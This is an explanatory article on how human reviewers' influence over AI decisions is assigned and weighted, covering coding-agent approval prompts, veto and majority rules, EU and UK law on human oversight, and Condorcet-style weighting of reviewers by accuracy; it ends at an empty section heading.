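# How human reviewers' influence over AI decisions is assigned and calibrated

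## What a reviewer's influence over an AI decision consists of

In human review of AI decisions, a person called a *reviewer* approves, rejects or changes an AI system's proposal before it takes effect. In many arrangements, the proposal cannot go ahead without the reviewer's approval, or *sign-off*. A human decision that differs from the system's recommendation is an *override*. Human review is used in medicine, hiring, air traffic control and software, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires natural persons to oversee high-risk AI systems (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, 2026). Requiring a reviewer does not settle how much that person's judgement should count, how a reviewer earns influence, or what should raise, lower or end that influence.

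Coding agents show a reviewer's influence most plainly. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent" to mean a language model inside a software loop, where it plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and repeats. The software can include checkpoints at which a person must approve the next step. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical checkpoint, where the agent stops midway through a task to request permission to run a command and the developer says yes or no. Checking the finished code cannot replace this approval, because a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a secret, without leaving any trace in the code.

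In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, one such prompt shows the description "Run the test suite" and the command `npm test`. The developer can say no, say yes, say yes and tell the tool not to ask again about commands that begin this way, or say yes and switch to "auto mode", in which a second model reviews later actions in her place. All three yeses let the command run, but they differ greatly in how much else they approve. A plain yes covers only that action. "Don't ask again" saves a rule that applies to every later session in that code repository, and switching to auto mode hands most later decisions to the second model.

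For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they answer such requests. Their answers depended on the action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, the environment the agent ran in, and how familiar they were with it. These factors influence the reviewer's verdict, but the effect of that verdict depends on how the review is set up.

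### Four forms of influence

A reviewer's most basic influence is the right to review at all. On GitHub, the code-hosting service, a team can require human approval before software goes live. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, it can name up to six people or teams as reviewers and can bar whoever started the release from approving it. People who aren't named as reviewers have no say, however good their judgement. Those who have the right to review don't always use it. Of the 203 developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 64% said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review.

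A *veto* is one person's power to stop an action without anyone else's agreement. GitHub also offers vetoes over proposed changes to shared code. *Approving a pull request with required reviews* describes settings under which a reviewer with write access who requests changes blocks the merge until that same reviewer approves. Owners and administrators, however, can merge without any approving review. Often, one person can veto an action and someone else can restart it.

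Where several reviewers judge the same action, each has a *weight* in the pooled verdict: how far that one person's verdict moves the final decision. Suppose three reviewers vote. Write *x* = 1 for a reviewer who rejects and *x* = 0 for one who approves, give each a weight *w*, and stop the action if

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ ≥ *t*.

With three reviewers whose weights all equal 1, a threshold *t* of 1 gives everyone a veto, 2 is majority rule, and 3 requires all of them to reject an action to stop it. If one reviewer has weight 2 and the threshold is 2, that reviewer can stop an action alone, but the other two must both reject it to do so. The threshold therefore matters as much as the weights, though it is easy to overlook. One standard proposal sets each weight by the log-odds that the reviewer is right.

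The last form of influence is the share of cases that reach the person. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks it can touch, and any action that crosses the boundary needs approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Under manual approval, 720 would have interrupted the user. When a second agent reviewed those requests instead, 713 went ahead and 7 were refused, and 3 of the 7 ended with a question to the user. These are OpenAI's figures for its own product, and the ratio will vary with the setup. *Auto-review* describes the sandbox and approval policy as unchanged, with only the reviewer being different. The user therefore has the same formal authority in both cases, but it reaches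 3 decisions instead of 720.

Such a setting can matter more than a reviewer's title. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode unless something overrides that default, and they resume prompting the user after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in total. Some other tools ask the user to approve a whole plan once rather than each step, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) explains. Escalating more actions to a reviewer does not always increase protection. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates five hundred, and the second has the worse outcome because its reviewer tires.

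### Catch rate, false-alarm rate and base rate

The value of a reviewer's verdicts depends on three numbers. The *catch rate* is the share of harmful or wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless or correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. Neither rate means much alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. The *base rate*, which doesn't depend on the reviewer, is the share of all proposed outputs that are harmful or wrong.

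The running example is an agent that proposes 50 actions a day to each reviewer. One action in 1,000 is harmful. A typical reviewer rejects 70% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones.

This reviewer sees a harmful action about once every 20 working days and lets one through about once every 67. She also rejects two or three harmless actions a day, so only about one in 72 of her rejections is right. That share is low almost entirely because harmful actions are rare, so it doesn't show that she is a bad reviewer.

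Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, provides measured rates to compare with these. In one arm of the experiment, 34 people without software backgrounds approved or denied every action of a simulated assistant over a scripted day. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task and let through 94.1% of those the task required, for a catch rate of about 60% and a false-alarm rate of about 6%. The invented reviewer's rates are therefore not far from those of real reviewers. But 7 of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, a base rate nearly four hundred times higher than 1 in 1,000. If the typical reviewer in the example faced that mix of actions and her rates stayed the same, nine in ten of her rejections would be right. Yan's experiment did not test whether people would keep the same rates when the bad action comes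 once a month.

A reviewer's influence also depends on the share of cases routed to her. If a filter forwards only half of the harmful actions to a reviewer with a 70% catch rate, her review stops 35% of all harmful actions. She never sees the other half, so better judgement would not help her stop those actions.

### What the combining rule does

Suppose three such reviewers judge each action independently. Their abilities stay the same, and only the rule for combining their judgments changes. If any one of them can veto an action, a harmful action gets through only when all three miss it, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time. But a harmless action gets through only when none of them vetoes it, which happens 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 85.7% of the time.

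| Rule for stopping an action | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped | Actions on which one given reviewer's verdict decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 70% | 5% | 100% |
| Any one of three may veto | 97.3% | 14.3% | 90% |
| Majority of three | 78.4% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| All three must reject | 34.3% | 0.01% | 0.3% |

At 50 actions a day, the veto rule stops about seven harmless actions daily and misses a harmful one roughly every 740 working days. Majority rule stops a harmless action about once in three days and misses a harmful one every 93 working days. The word "unanimity" can mislead, because requiring unanimous *approval* gives everyone a veto, while requiring unanimous *rejection* is the opposite extreme and is worse at stopping harm than one reviewer working alone. A rule that needs only one approval amounts to requiring unanimous rejection, provided all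 three reviewers look at the action and a single refusal doesn't block it.

The last column gives the chance that one reviewer's verdict changes the outcome, with the other two verdicts held fixed. Under the veto rule, a reviewer's verdict changes the outcome whenever the other two approve, which is most of the time because most actions are harmless. Under majority rule, it changes the outcome only when the other two disagree.

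When only harmful actions are counted, the order of those two rules reverses. Under the veto rule, a given reviewer's verdict decides only 9% of these actions, because one of the other two reviewers has usually caught the problem. Under majority rule, it decides 42%. The veto rule therefore gives a reviewer more power over the agent's ordinary work but less over whether harm occurs.

None of this is free, of course. Three people reading the same 50 actions could have covered 150 between them.

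### Independence

All the figures for three reviewers assume *independence*, meaning that when an action is harmful, whether one reviewer misses the harm doesn't affect the chance that another does. The same holds for false alarms when an action is harmless. Independent reviewers will still agree most of the time, because they are judging the same action and are usually right about it.

Reviewers who see the same screen tend to make the same errors. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts for coding agents commonly show the command but not its effects, and it lists uninformative prompts as a factor in 31 of the 290 reports it analysed. One of its examples is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Three reviewers who see only that command are hardly better placed to judge it than one. If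 one of them saw a preview of the file changes instead, their errors would probably overlap less.

Shared training has a similar effect, because reviewers who learned from the same checklist will tend to look for the same cues and miss those it omits. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which reviewers must have access to the relevant cues, notice them, and interpret them correctly, and prior beliefs and experience shape that interpretation.

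The damage depends on the combining rule. Suppose the prompt hides the harm from every reviewer in one harmful action out of ten, while each reviewer's overall catch rate stays at 70%. The veto rule then catches 89.0% of harmful actions instead of 97.3%, and adding reviewers cannot raise that above 90%. The catch rate under majority rule barely changes, at 78.6%. The veto rule loses more because its advantage comes from the chance that one reviewer will notice what the others missed.

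Yan's counts show the same effect in real verdicts, though the paper does not discuss independence. Of the 34 people who judged every action, 30 approved a call to the airport that nobody had requested, while the other six overreach actions each got between 7 and 12 approvals. On average, a person approved about 40% of the overreach. Cubing that average suggests that three reviewers with vetoes would all miss an overreach action 6.6% of the time. Drawing three of the 34 at random for each action and averaging the results gives about 12%, most of it from the airport call. It may well be that a call to confirm a flight does little harm and that the 30 were content to have it made. If so, reviewers can depart together from the official definition of an error, which matters for anyone scoring them against it.

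Reviewers can also affect each other's effort. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse across the two people designated to oversee it. If each reads less closely because the other will also look, each catches fewer errors, and an estimate based on their earlier individual catch rates will overstate how many the pair will catch.

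### Four views of how to allocate influence

*Full authority by role* gives an organisation's authorised reviewers complete sign-off over the cases assigned to them. A reviewer with a poor record may lose the role, but their verdicts keep full force for as long as they hold it.

*Weight by measured accuracy* gives more say to reviewers who have done better on items with known answers. Other things being equal, a reviewer who caught nine of ten planted errors would have more influence on the outcome than one who caught five, regardless of their job titles.

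*Weight by agreement with others* scores each reviewer by how often her verdicts match the group's final verdict, so it doesn't need known answers. If a reviewer repeatedly disagrees with the group, her verdicts are given less weight.

In *allocation by a model*, software estimates for each case whether the person or the machine is more likely to be right. The reviewer then influences only the cases that the model defers, meaning those it passes to a human instead of deciding itself.

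These views differ on whether unequal weights improve decisions at all, and on how anyone could measure a reviewer's accuracy when a harmful action occurs once a month. They also differ on how much weight a reviewer with no record should have at first, and on what should lead an organisation to reduce a reviewer's influence later.

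## The case for giving every authorised reviewer full sign-off

Suppose a company has two reviewers, one who catches 70% of harmful actions and one who catches 85%. Under full authority by role, each has complete sign-off over her own queue. In the running example, the better reviewer lets a harmful action through about every 133 working days, half as often as the typical one. Anyone defending this view has to explain why a company that knows about the gap should leave their authority equal.

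### Why authority might belong to the office

On this view, skill still matters when an organisation appoints a reviewer, trains her and decides whether to keep her. Between those decisions she keeps full authority, much as a judge whose ruling is reversed on appeal keeps a full vote in the next case.

People affected by a decision need someone who can change it. Suppose three reviewers with weights of 3, 1 and 1 decide on a loan, and the bank refuses it if the votes against reach 3. The reviewer with weight 3 decides alone, so an applicant who persuades the other two that the refusal was a mistake gains nothing. Under sign-off by role, the applicant can find out who approved the refusal, ask for that person's reasons and challenge them.

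The company that runs an AI system usually also judges which of a reviewer's rejections were mistakes, and it may well want fewer interruptions. If every rejection it judges mistaken reduces her influence, she has a reason to approve when in doubt. Letting her keep full sign-off until the company openly removes her gives her some protection from that pressure.

Finally, some of a reviewer's judgments can't be checked against a known correct answer. Gaube and colleagues include judgments about justice and fairness among the tasks of human oversight. A reviewer who rejects a shortlist of job applicants as unfair may be right even though no later event will prove it. Testing whether she catches known errors would not measure this part of her job.

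Not all of these arguments apply to coding agents. If an agent deletes the wrong database, everyone can agree afterwards that this was an error, and there is often no applicant to appeal. But the worry about who scores the reviewers applies fully.

This view depends on the organisation appointing and removing reviewers well. A reviewer with a 30% catch rate lets a harmful action through about every 29 working days, and continues to do so until somebody notices.

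### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. *Article 14*, the Act's main oversight rule, requires the provider to enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it and interpret its output. They must be able to disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation, and to stop the system. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves a good deal of room for judgement.

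The European Commission's *Article 26* sets most of the conditions on the reviewer. A deployer must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It otherwise remains free to organise its own staff and resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures.

This is close to the view that authority comes with the office. The Act requires the deployer to choose suitable people and give them real power, but it does not tie that power to their results. Article 15 requires providers to state a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but the Act has no matching requirement for the person who oversees the system.

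The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) takes a similar approach in its amendment to the Act's rule on AI literacy, meaning the knowledge that staff need to use AI systems sensibly. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's literacy, but they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Literacy isn't the same as accuracy in review, but legislators considered individual competence here and chose not to set a level for it.

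The same amendment delayed the oversight rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as sifting job applications, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law. The legislators' reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will generally cover a system already on the market by the relevant date only if its design then changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

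Conditions without numerical thresholds are easy to satisfy on paper. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it proves human oversight. A chart can show a reviewer's title, but not whether she understands the system or has time to read what she approves.

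### The two-person rule

The AI Act comes closest to a rule about reviewers' weights in its provisions on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

This gives each of the two reviewers a veto over acting on the match, and their votes count equally. At the running example's rates, which are not measurements of face matching, one typical reviewer lets through 30% of false matches and rejects 5% of correct ones. Two who err independently would let through 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of false matches but reject almost 10% of correct ones.

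The benefit of a second reviewer depends largely on the two people checking separately. If the second person only countersigns, the pair is no better than the first person alone. Even separate checks can both fail if the two people see the same blurred image.

The rule requires the same number of reviewers regardless of their measured skill. An expert who catches 95% of false matches would let through 5% on her own, fewer than the typical pair, but the deployer still could not act on her confirmation alone. Someone who favours performance weighting will find that wasteful. A defender of the rule can answer that it also protects against carelessness and corruption, and that the expert's past score offers less protection against either. Adding a typical colleague would also reduce the share of false matches let through from 5% to 1.5%.

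EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for a second person in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. This is a large exception, and a false match in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty.

### When a human decision counts as human

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are for some contracts, decisions that a law authorises and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

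European data protection regulators have advised that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by adding token human review. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result, the regulators still treat the decision as solely automated.

The EU's Court of Justice took up a related question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked about her data, the agency told her her score and outlined its method. It refused to disclose how it weighted the elements of the score, citing trade secrecy, and added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

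If that last point had succeeded, she could not have got an explanation from anyone, as the German court that referred the case recognised. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it had not made a decision, and the lender could not have explained a score whose workings it did not know.

The CJEU closed this gap by looking at how the lender used the score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's finding that an insufficient score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal. Producing the score therefore counted as an automated decision where the lender drew strongly on it. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the CJEU took its account of the lender's practice from the German court. It did not measure that practice itself.

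How strongly a decision draws on a score is very nearly a question of how much weight the machine has. The CJEU set no percentage for that weight, and a percentage would be hard to interpret. In the running example, a perfect reviewer would reject one action in 1,000. The typical reviewer rejects about one in 20, nearly always by mistake. Someone who approves everything unread rejects none. The rate of agreement with the agent therefore barely distinguishes the perfect reviewer from the one who never reads.

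The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act sets no measured standard for meaningful involvement, but it lets a minister make regulations on which kinds of case do or do not have it. A minister could perhaps use that power to set such a standard.

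California sets more specific requirements for reviewers. The California Privacy Protection Agency's 2025 rules on automated decisions cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing and employment. Businesses already using it in those areas must comply by 1 January 2027. To count as involved in a decision, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. These conditions do not include a standard for how accurate the reviewer's decisions must be.

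### A floor under the reviewer's influence

These rules set a minimum for human involvement, but none of them sets a catch rate, gives one reviewer more weight than another, or requires full sign-off for everyone. The two-person rule denies full sign-off to any single reviewer. Suppose a bank gives a model's vote weight 3 and its only human reviewer's vote weight 1, and refuses a loan when the votes for refusal total at least 3. The reviewer can neither prevent a refusal nor cause one. The bank would struggle to call her involvement meaningful under any of these rules, however fairly it had calculated her weight.

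An employer could give reviewers unequal weight above that minimum. It could assign harder cases to its more accurate reviewers, or let them overrule colleagues, provided the people responsible for oversight could still reverse the system's output. Article 14 is unclear on whether each of them must be able to do so alone. If each must, majority voting among reviewers might not comply, because a single dissenter could not reverse the output.

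These laws would probably not apply to an ordinary coding agent, because it doesn't make significant decisions about people and isn't one of the Act's high-risk uses. The reviewer in the running example gets her authority from her employer, who could use the laws as a model but probably isn't required to follow them.

### Green's objection

A reviewer who has the title, the training and the power to override may still be unable to do the job. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people cannot reliably perform the functions the policies give them. He also concluded that, by promising that a person will catch the errors, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms without fixing the flaws.

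The obvious reply, that imperfect review is better than none, depends on what would happen without the reviewer. If the company would have used the agent anyway, the typical reviewer in the running example prevents 70% of the harm. If it would not have used the agent without her, her presence allows the remaining 30% to happen. Green's objection is strongest in the second case, and measuring her accuracy cannot establish which case applies.

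The objection applies only partly to the AI Act. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the European Commission's position that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", so a company can't drop the Act's other duties by adding a reviewer. That position comes from the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), which are not binding. As of May 2026, the Commission had not yet issued its guidance on how to meet the high-risk requirements.

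Article 22 of the GDPR is more open to criticism. It does not apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement, so the applicant loses the right it provides to contest the decision. An applicant may therefore have fewer rights under the article if a bank appoints a competent reviewer than if it appoints nobody. This is a problem for the argument that reviewers should have authority because it makes decisions contestable.

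Green proposes moving from human oversight to *institutional oversight*. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process. If an agency planned to have trained officials check each case, for example, it would have to show that they catch the errors in those cases in the time they are given.

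Reviewers could keep full sign-off under this proposal, because the test applies to the arrangement as a whole, not to each reviewer's standing within it. The evidence it requires is also easier to collect. If 20 reviewers each judge 10 known errors, the 200 verdicts are enough to estimate the group's average catch rate to within about six percentage points either way, but 10 verdicts are too few to estimate any one reviewer's rate with much precision. The democratic half of the proposal is harder to transfer, because the public doesn't vote on whether a software company installs a coding agent.

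Gaube and colleagues describe two kinds of oversight that a private organisation could use instead, both placed above the people who check single outputs. In *systemic* oversight, developers watch the system's behaviour over many cases and redesign or retrain it. In *compliance* oversight, officers enforce legal and contractual duties. In their hospital example, a compliance officer can use reports from patients to order that a model be retrained, so the radiologist who reads each scan isn't the only protection against a model that has started to go wrong.

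### Elish's objection

People can also be held answerable for outcomes they had little control over. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. One of its cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested it was shut, and much of the blame fell on the operators.

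Full sign-off could produce the same result simply because individual reviewers' errors add up. A company with 20 typical reviewers should expect a harmful action to get through about three times in every ten working days, and it can calculate this before anyone starts work. But each harmful approval carries one reviewer's name, and her colleagues' records show no failures that day. The company can then treat a failure rate it accepted in advance as one employee's lapse.

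SCHUFA's defence was similar but on a larger scale. The agency said the lender made the decision, although a low SCHUFA score nearly always led to a refusal. The CJEU did not accept that the formal decision-maker was the only one. Its reasoning suggests a reply to Elish, in which responsibility follows actual influence over the result and extends beyond the last person to sign off.

The AI Act partly does this as well. Under Article 26, a deployer must monitor how a high-risk system operates, suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and report serious incidents. Those duties belong to the organisation even when a named employee approved the output. The deployer's duty to give her "necessary support" also makes it harder to blame her for missing something she lacked the time or information to find. How much harder will depend on regulators and courts, which have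 yet to apply these rules.

It also helps to separate answering for a decision from taking the blame for it. A reviewer can owe an applicant an explanation, and have the power to correct a mistake, without being blamed for it. Hospitals and airlines often ask staff to explain errors without blame, because people who expect punishment tend to report fewer errors.

Elish's objection doesn't clearly favour unequal weights. Halving a reviewer's weight reduces her control but leaves her name on the record, so she is worse off unless the organisation also reduces her exposure. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency" to prevent harm, and a low weight can have that effect. Full sign-off at least lets the person who must answer for an action stop it, though it can't give her the knowledge to recognise when she should. The colleague who catches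 85% of harmful actions has more of that knowledge, but her employer benefits from it only in her own queue.

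## The case for weighting reviewers by measured accuracy

When several people judge the same action, an employer can make better use of its best reviewer by giving her verdict more weight than the others'. Performance weighting bases each reviewer's weight on how well they judge items whose correct answers the employer knows. The argument for it is largely mathematical and grew out of an older result about equal votes.

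### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet proved the first jury theorem in 1785. It applies when a group chooses between two options by majority vote, as when a jury decides between guilty and innocent. The theorem assumes that the voters are competent and independent (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*).

In the simplest version, every voter has the same probability *p* of being right. If *p* is above one half, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows. Three reviewers who are each right 60% of the time reach 64.8% by majority vote, eleven reach about 75%, and 101 reach about 98%. If *p* is below one half, the majority's accuracy falls as the group grows, and three reviewers who are each right 40% of the time reach only 35.2%.

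Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that independence and competence are in fundamental tension. For example, when the approval prompt hides the harm in some actions, reviewers tend to miss the same harmful actions. An analyst could restore independence by treating the hidden cases separately, but no reviewer is competent in those cases.

The theorem also assumes that all voters are equally accurate. A majority vote among about 40 reviewers who are each right 60% of the time is only as accurate as one reviewer who is right 90% of the time, and an employer with both kinds on a panel can't rely on the theorem for guidance.

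### Log-odds weights

In 1982, Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush found the best rule for a panel whose members differ in accuracy. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2018) restates the rule with its assumptions: the verdicts are independent, each reviewer's accuracy is known, and the two possible answers are equally likely before anyone votes. The simple form of the rule also assumes that a reviewer is equally likely to be right whether the action is harmful or harmless.

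The odds of harm therefore start at 1 to 1. A reviewer with accuracy *p* rejects a harmful action with probability *p* and a harmless one with probability 1 − *p*. Her rejection multiplies the odds of harm by *p*/(1 − *p*), and her approval divides them by the same amount. Because the verdicts are independent, the factors for different reviewers multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

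log-odds of harm = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ, where *w* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

Here *x* is +1 for a rejection and −1 for an approval. If the sum is positive, harm is more likely than not and the panel should stop the action. This rule picks the more probable answer for every pattern of verdicts, so no other rule can be right more often.

For example, three reviewers with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 have weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, using natural logarithms. The second and third have a combined weight of 0.81, so they can never outvote the first. The panel is therefore right 90% of the time, compared with 79.2% if all votes counted equally.

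The whole difference comes from cases where the first reviewer disagrees with both of the others. This happens on 18% of actions, and she is right in four out of five of them, but majority rule always sides with the other two. Overruling her would be justified only if at least six reviewers who are each 60% accurate all disagreed with her.

Weighting reviewers by accuracy doesn't always change the decision, even when their accuracies differ. If three reviewers have accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, their weights are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.85. The second and third reviewers can together outvote the first, so the weighted rule gives the same result as majority rule and is right 82.6% of the time. With three reviewers and no ties, any positive weights amount either to majority rule or to letting one person decide. An employer with a panel that small therefore needs to know only whether its best reviewer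 is accurate enough to outweigh the other two.

A company can also get part of the benefit by choosing who votes and then counting the votes equally. *Online Mixture of Experts* (Liu and Etesami, 2025) applies this idea to committees of language models. It proves that if the models err independently, the best equal-vote committee always consists of the most accurate ones. If three models have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the best committee is the first model alone.

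The formula gives strange results at the extremes. A reviewer who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One who is right 40% of the time gets a negative weight, so her approval counts as evidence of harm. A reviewer with a perfect test record gets an infinite weight, even if the test had only five items.

Berend and Kontorovich studied how weighting rules perform when an organisation has to estimate accuracy from such tests. In one set of simulations, they drew the accuracies of five experts at random. The log-odds formula needed about 60 test items per expert before it beat a more cautious rule, which weights each expert by how far her score exceeds one half. A third rule, which combined the test results with a prior, beat both. The log-odds weights are therefore best only when the organisation knows the accuracies well.

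### Separate weights for rejections and approvals

A single accuracy figure is also a poor basis for weighting reviewers when harm is rare. The typical reviewer in the running example is right about 95% of the time, which would give her a weight of 2.9. Someone who approves everything unread is right 99.9% of the time and would get 6.9. The employer has to measure catch rates and false-alarm rates separately to avoid giving him the greater weight.

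Chair and Varshney worked out the rule for this case in 1986, and engineers use it to combine the signals of imperfect sensors. *Heart Rate Variability and Respiration Signal as Diagnostic Tools* (2016), for example, uses it to pool several detection algorithms in research on sepsis in newborn babies. Write *b* for the base rate, *c* for a reviewer's catch rate and *f* for her false-alarm rate. Let *S* be the cost of stopping a harmless action and *H* the cost of letting a harmful one through. The panel should stop the action if

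log(*b*/(1 − *b*)) + Σ log(*c*/*f*) + Σ log((1 − *c*)/(1 − *f*)) ≥ log(*S*/*H*).

The first sum covers the reviewers who rejected the action, and the second covers those who approved it. A rejection multiplies the odds of harm by *c*/*f*, the reviewer's catch rate divided by her false-alarm rate. An approval multiplies them by (1 − *c*)/(1 − *f*), the share of harmful actions she approves divided by the share of harmless actions she approves. Both multipliers are called *likelihood ratios*. For the man who approves everything, the second ratio is 1, so his approval correctly leaves the odds unchanged.

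A rejection from the typical reviewer multiplies the odds of harm by 0.70/0.05 = 14, from 1:999 to 14:999. This raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1.4%, the same one in 72 as before. Honouring her rejection is worthwhile only if letting a harmful action through is at least 71 times as bad as stopping a harmless one. A deleted customer database is easily that bad, but a badly named file probably isn't.

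A weak reviewer might reject 30% of harmful actions and 20% of harmless ones. Her rejection multiplies the odds of harm by only 1.5, which raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.15%. Stopping the action is then worthwhile only if the harm would be at least 666 times as bad as a needless stop.

| Reviewer's catch rate and false-alarm rate | Chance of harm after she rejects | Chance of harm after she approves | Her verdict should decide if harm costs this many times a needless stop |
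|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 5% (typical) | 1.4% | 0.032% | 71 to 3,160 |
| 85% and 5% | 1.7% | 0.016% | 59 to 6,330 |
| 70% and 1% | 6.5% | 0.030% | 14 to 3,300 |
| 30% and 20% (weak) | 0.15% | 0.088% | 666 to 1,140 |

The figures in the last column assume that the reviewer is the only one judging the action. The action should go ahead below the lower figure even if she rejects it, and should not go ahead above the upper figure even if she approves it.

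The company should therefore treat the power to stop an action separately from the power to approve one. Without review, it should let the agent act as long as a harmful action is less than 999 times as bad as a needless stop. In that range, only a rejection can change the decision. Above that ratio, the company should block the action by default, and only an approval can change the decision. A typical reviewer's approval is enough to release actions up to a ratio of about 3,160, but a weak reviewer's is enough only up to about 1,140, so a weak reviewer should have almost no power to release a dangerous action.

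The power to approve actions and the power to reject them should depend on different skills. Raising a reviewer's catch rate from 70% to 85% halves the chance of harm after an approval but barely strengthens a rejection as evidence of harm. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% makes that evidence about five times as strong, with little effect on the risk after an approval. An employer choosing who can approve dangerous actions should therefore look mainly at catch rates.

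The harm done by a needless rejection also depends on what happens next. If the action only goes to a second reviewer, a false alarm takes a few minutes of that reviewer's time, so wrongly approving an action becomes worse relative to wrongly rejecting one. A less accurate reviewer's rejection may then justify a second look even where it wouldn't justify a final refusal.

Suppose a harmful action is 500 times as bad as a needless stop. One rejection from the typical reviewer is then enough to stop the action. Rejections from two weak reviewers are just enough to stop it, but one is not. If the typical reviewer has rejected the action, fifteen weak reviewers, all judging independently, would have to approve it before it could go ahead.

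Separating the errors changes Condorcet's conclusion too. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, point out that his theorem implicitly assumes that each voter is equally accurate whichever answer is true. The weak reviewer is right about 80% of the time, nearly always because she approved something harmless. A large panel of people like her, deciding by majority vote, would be almost perfect by overall accuracy, as Condorcet's reasoning implies, and right about 99.9% of the time. But it would approve practically every harmful action, since only 30% of its members would reject one.

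A group's *quorum* is the share of its reviewers who must reject an action to stop it. Marshall and colleagues show that a large group needs a quorum between its members' false-alarm rate and their catch rate to catch more harmful actions and raise fewer false alarms than they do individually. For typical reviewers, that range is 5% to 70%, so a majority vote works. For weak reviewers, it is 20% to 30%. If 25 rejections were enough to stop an action, a hundred weak reviewers would together catch about 89% of harmful actions and stop about 13% of harmless ones. That catch rate is respectable, but a hundred reviewers is far too many to be practical.

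The rule requires knowing each judge's error rates, the base rate and the costs, as *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) notes. According to *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026), it is optimal only among rules that use nothing but the judges' decisions, and only when those decisions are fixed and are independent given the true state.

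People fit these conditions less well than sensors do. A reviewer who learns that her rejections rarely stop anything may start rejecting more freely, which would change both of her rates and make her weight wrong. She may also write "this deletes the production database" beside her rejection, and a rule that counts only verdicts would ignore that reason, which is more useful than the verdict. The proof also covers only two options, so it doesn't automatically extend to a reviewer who can change a proposal instead of approving or rejecting it.

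### How Cooke's Classical Model computes weights

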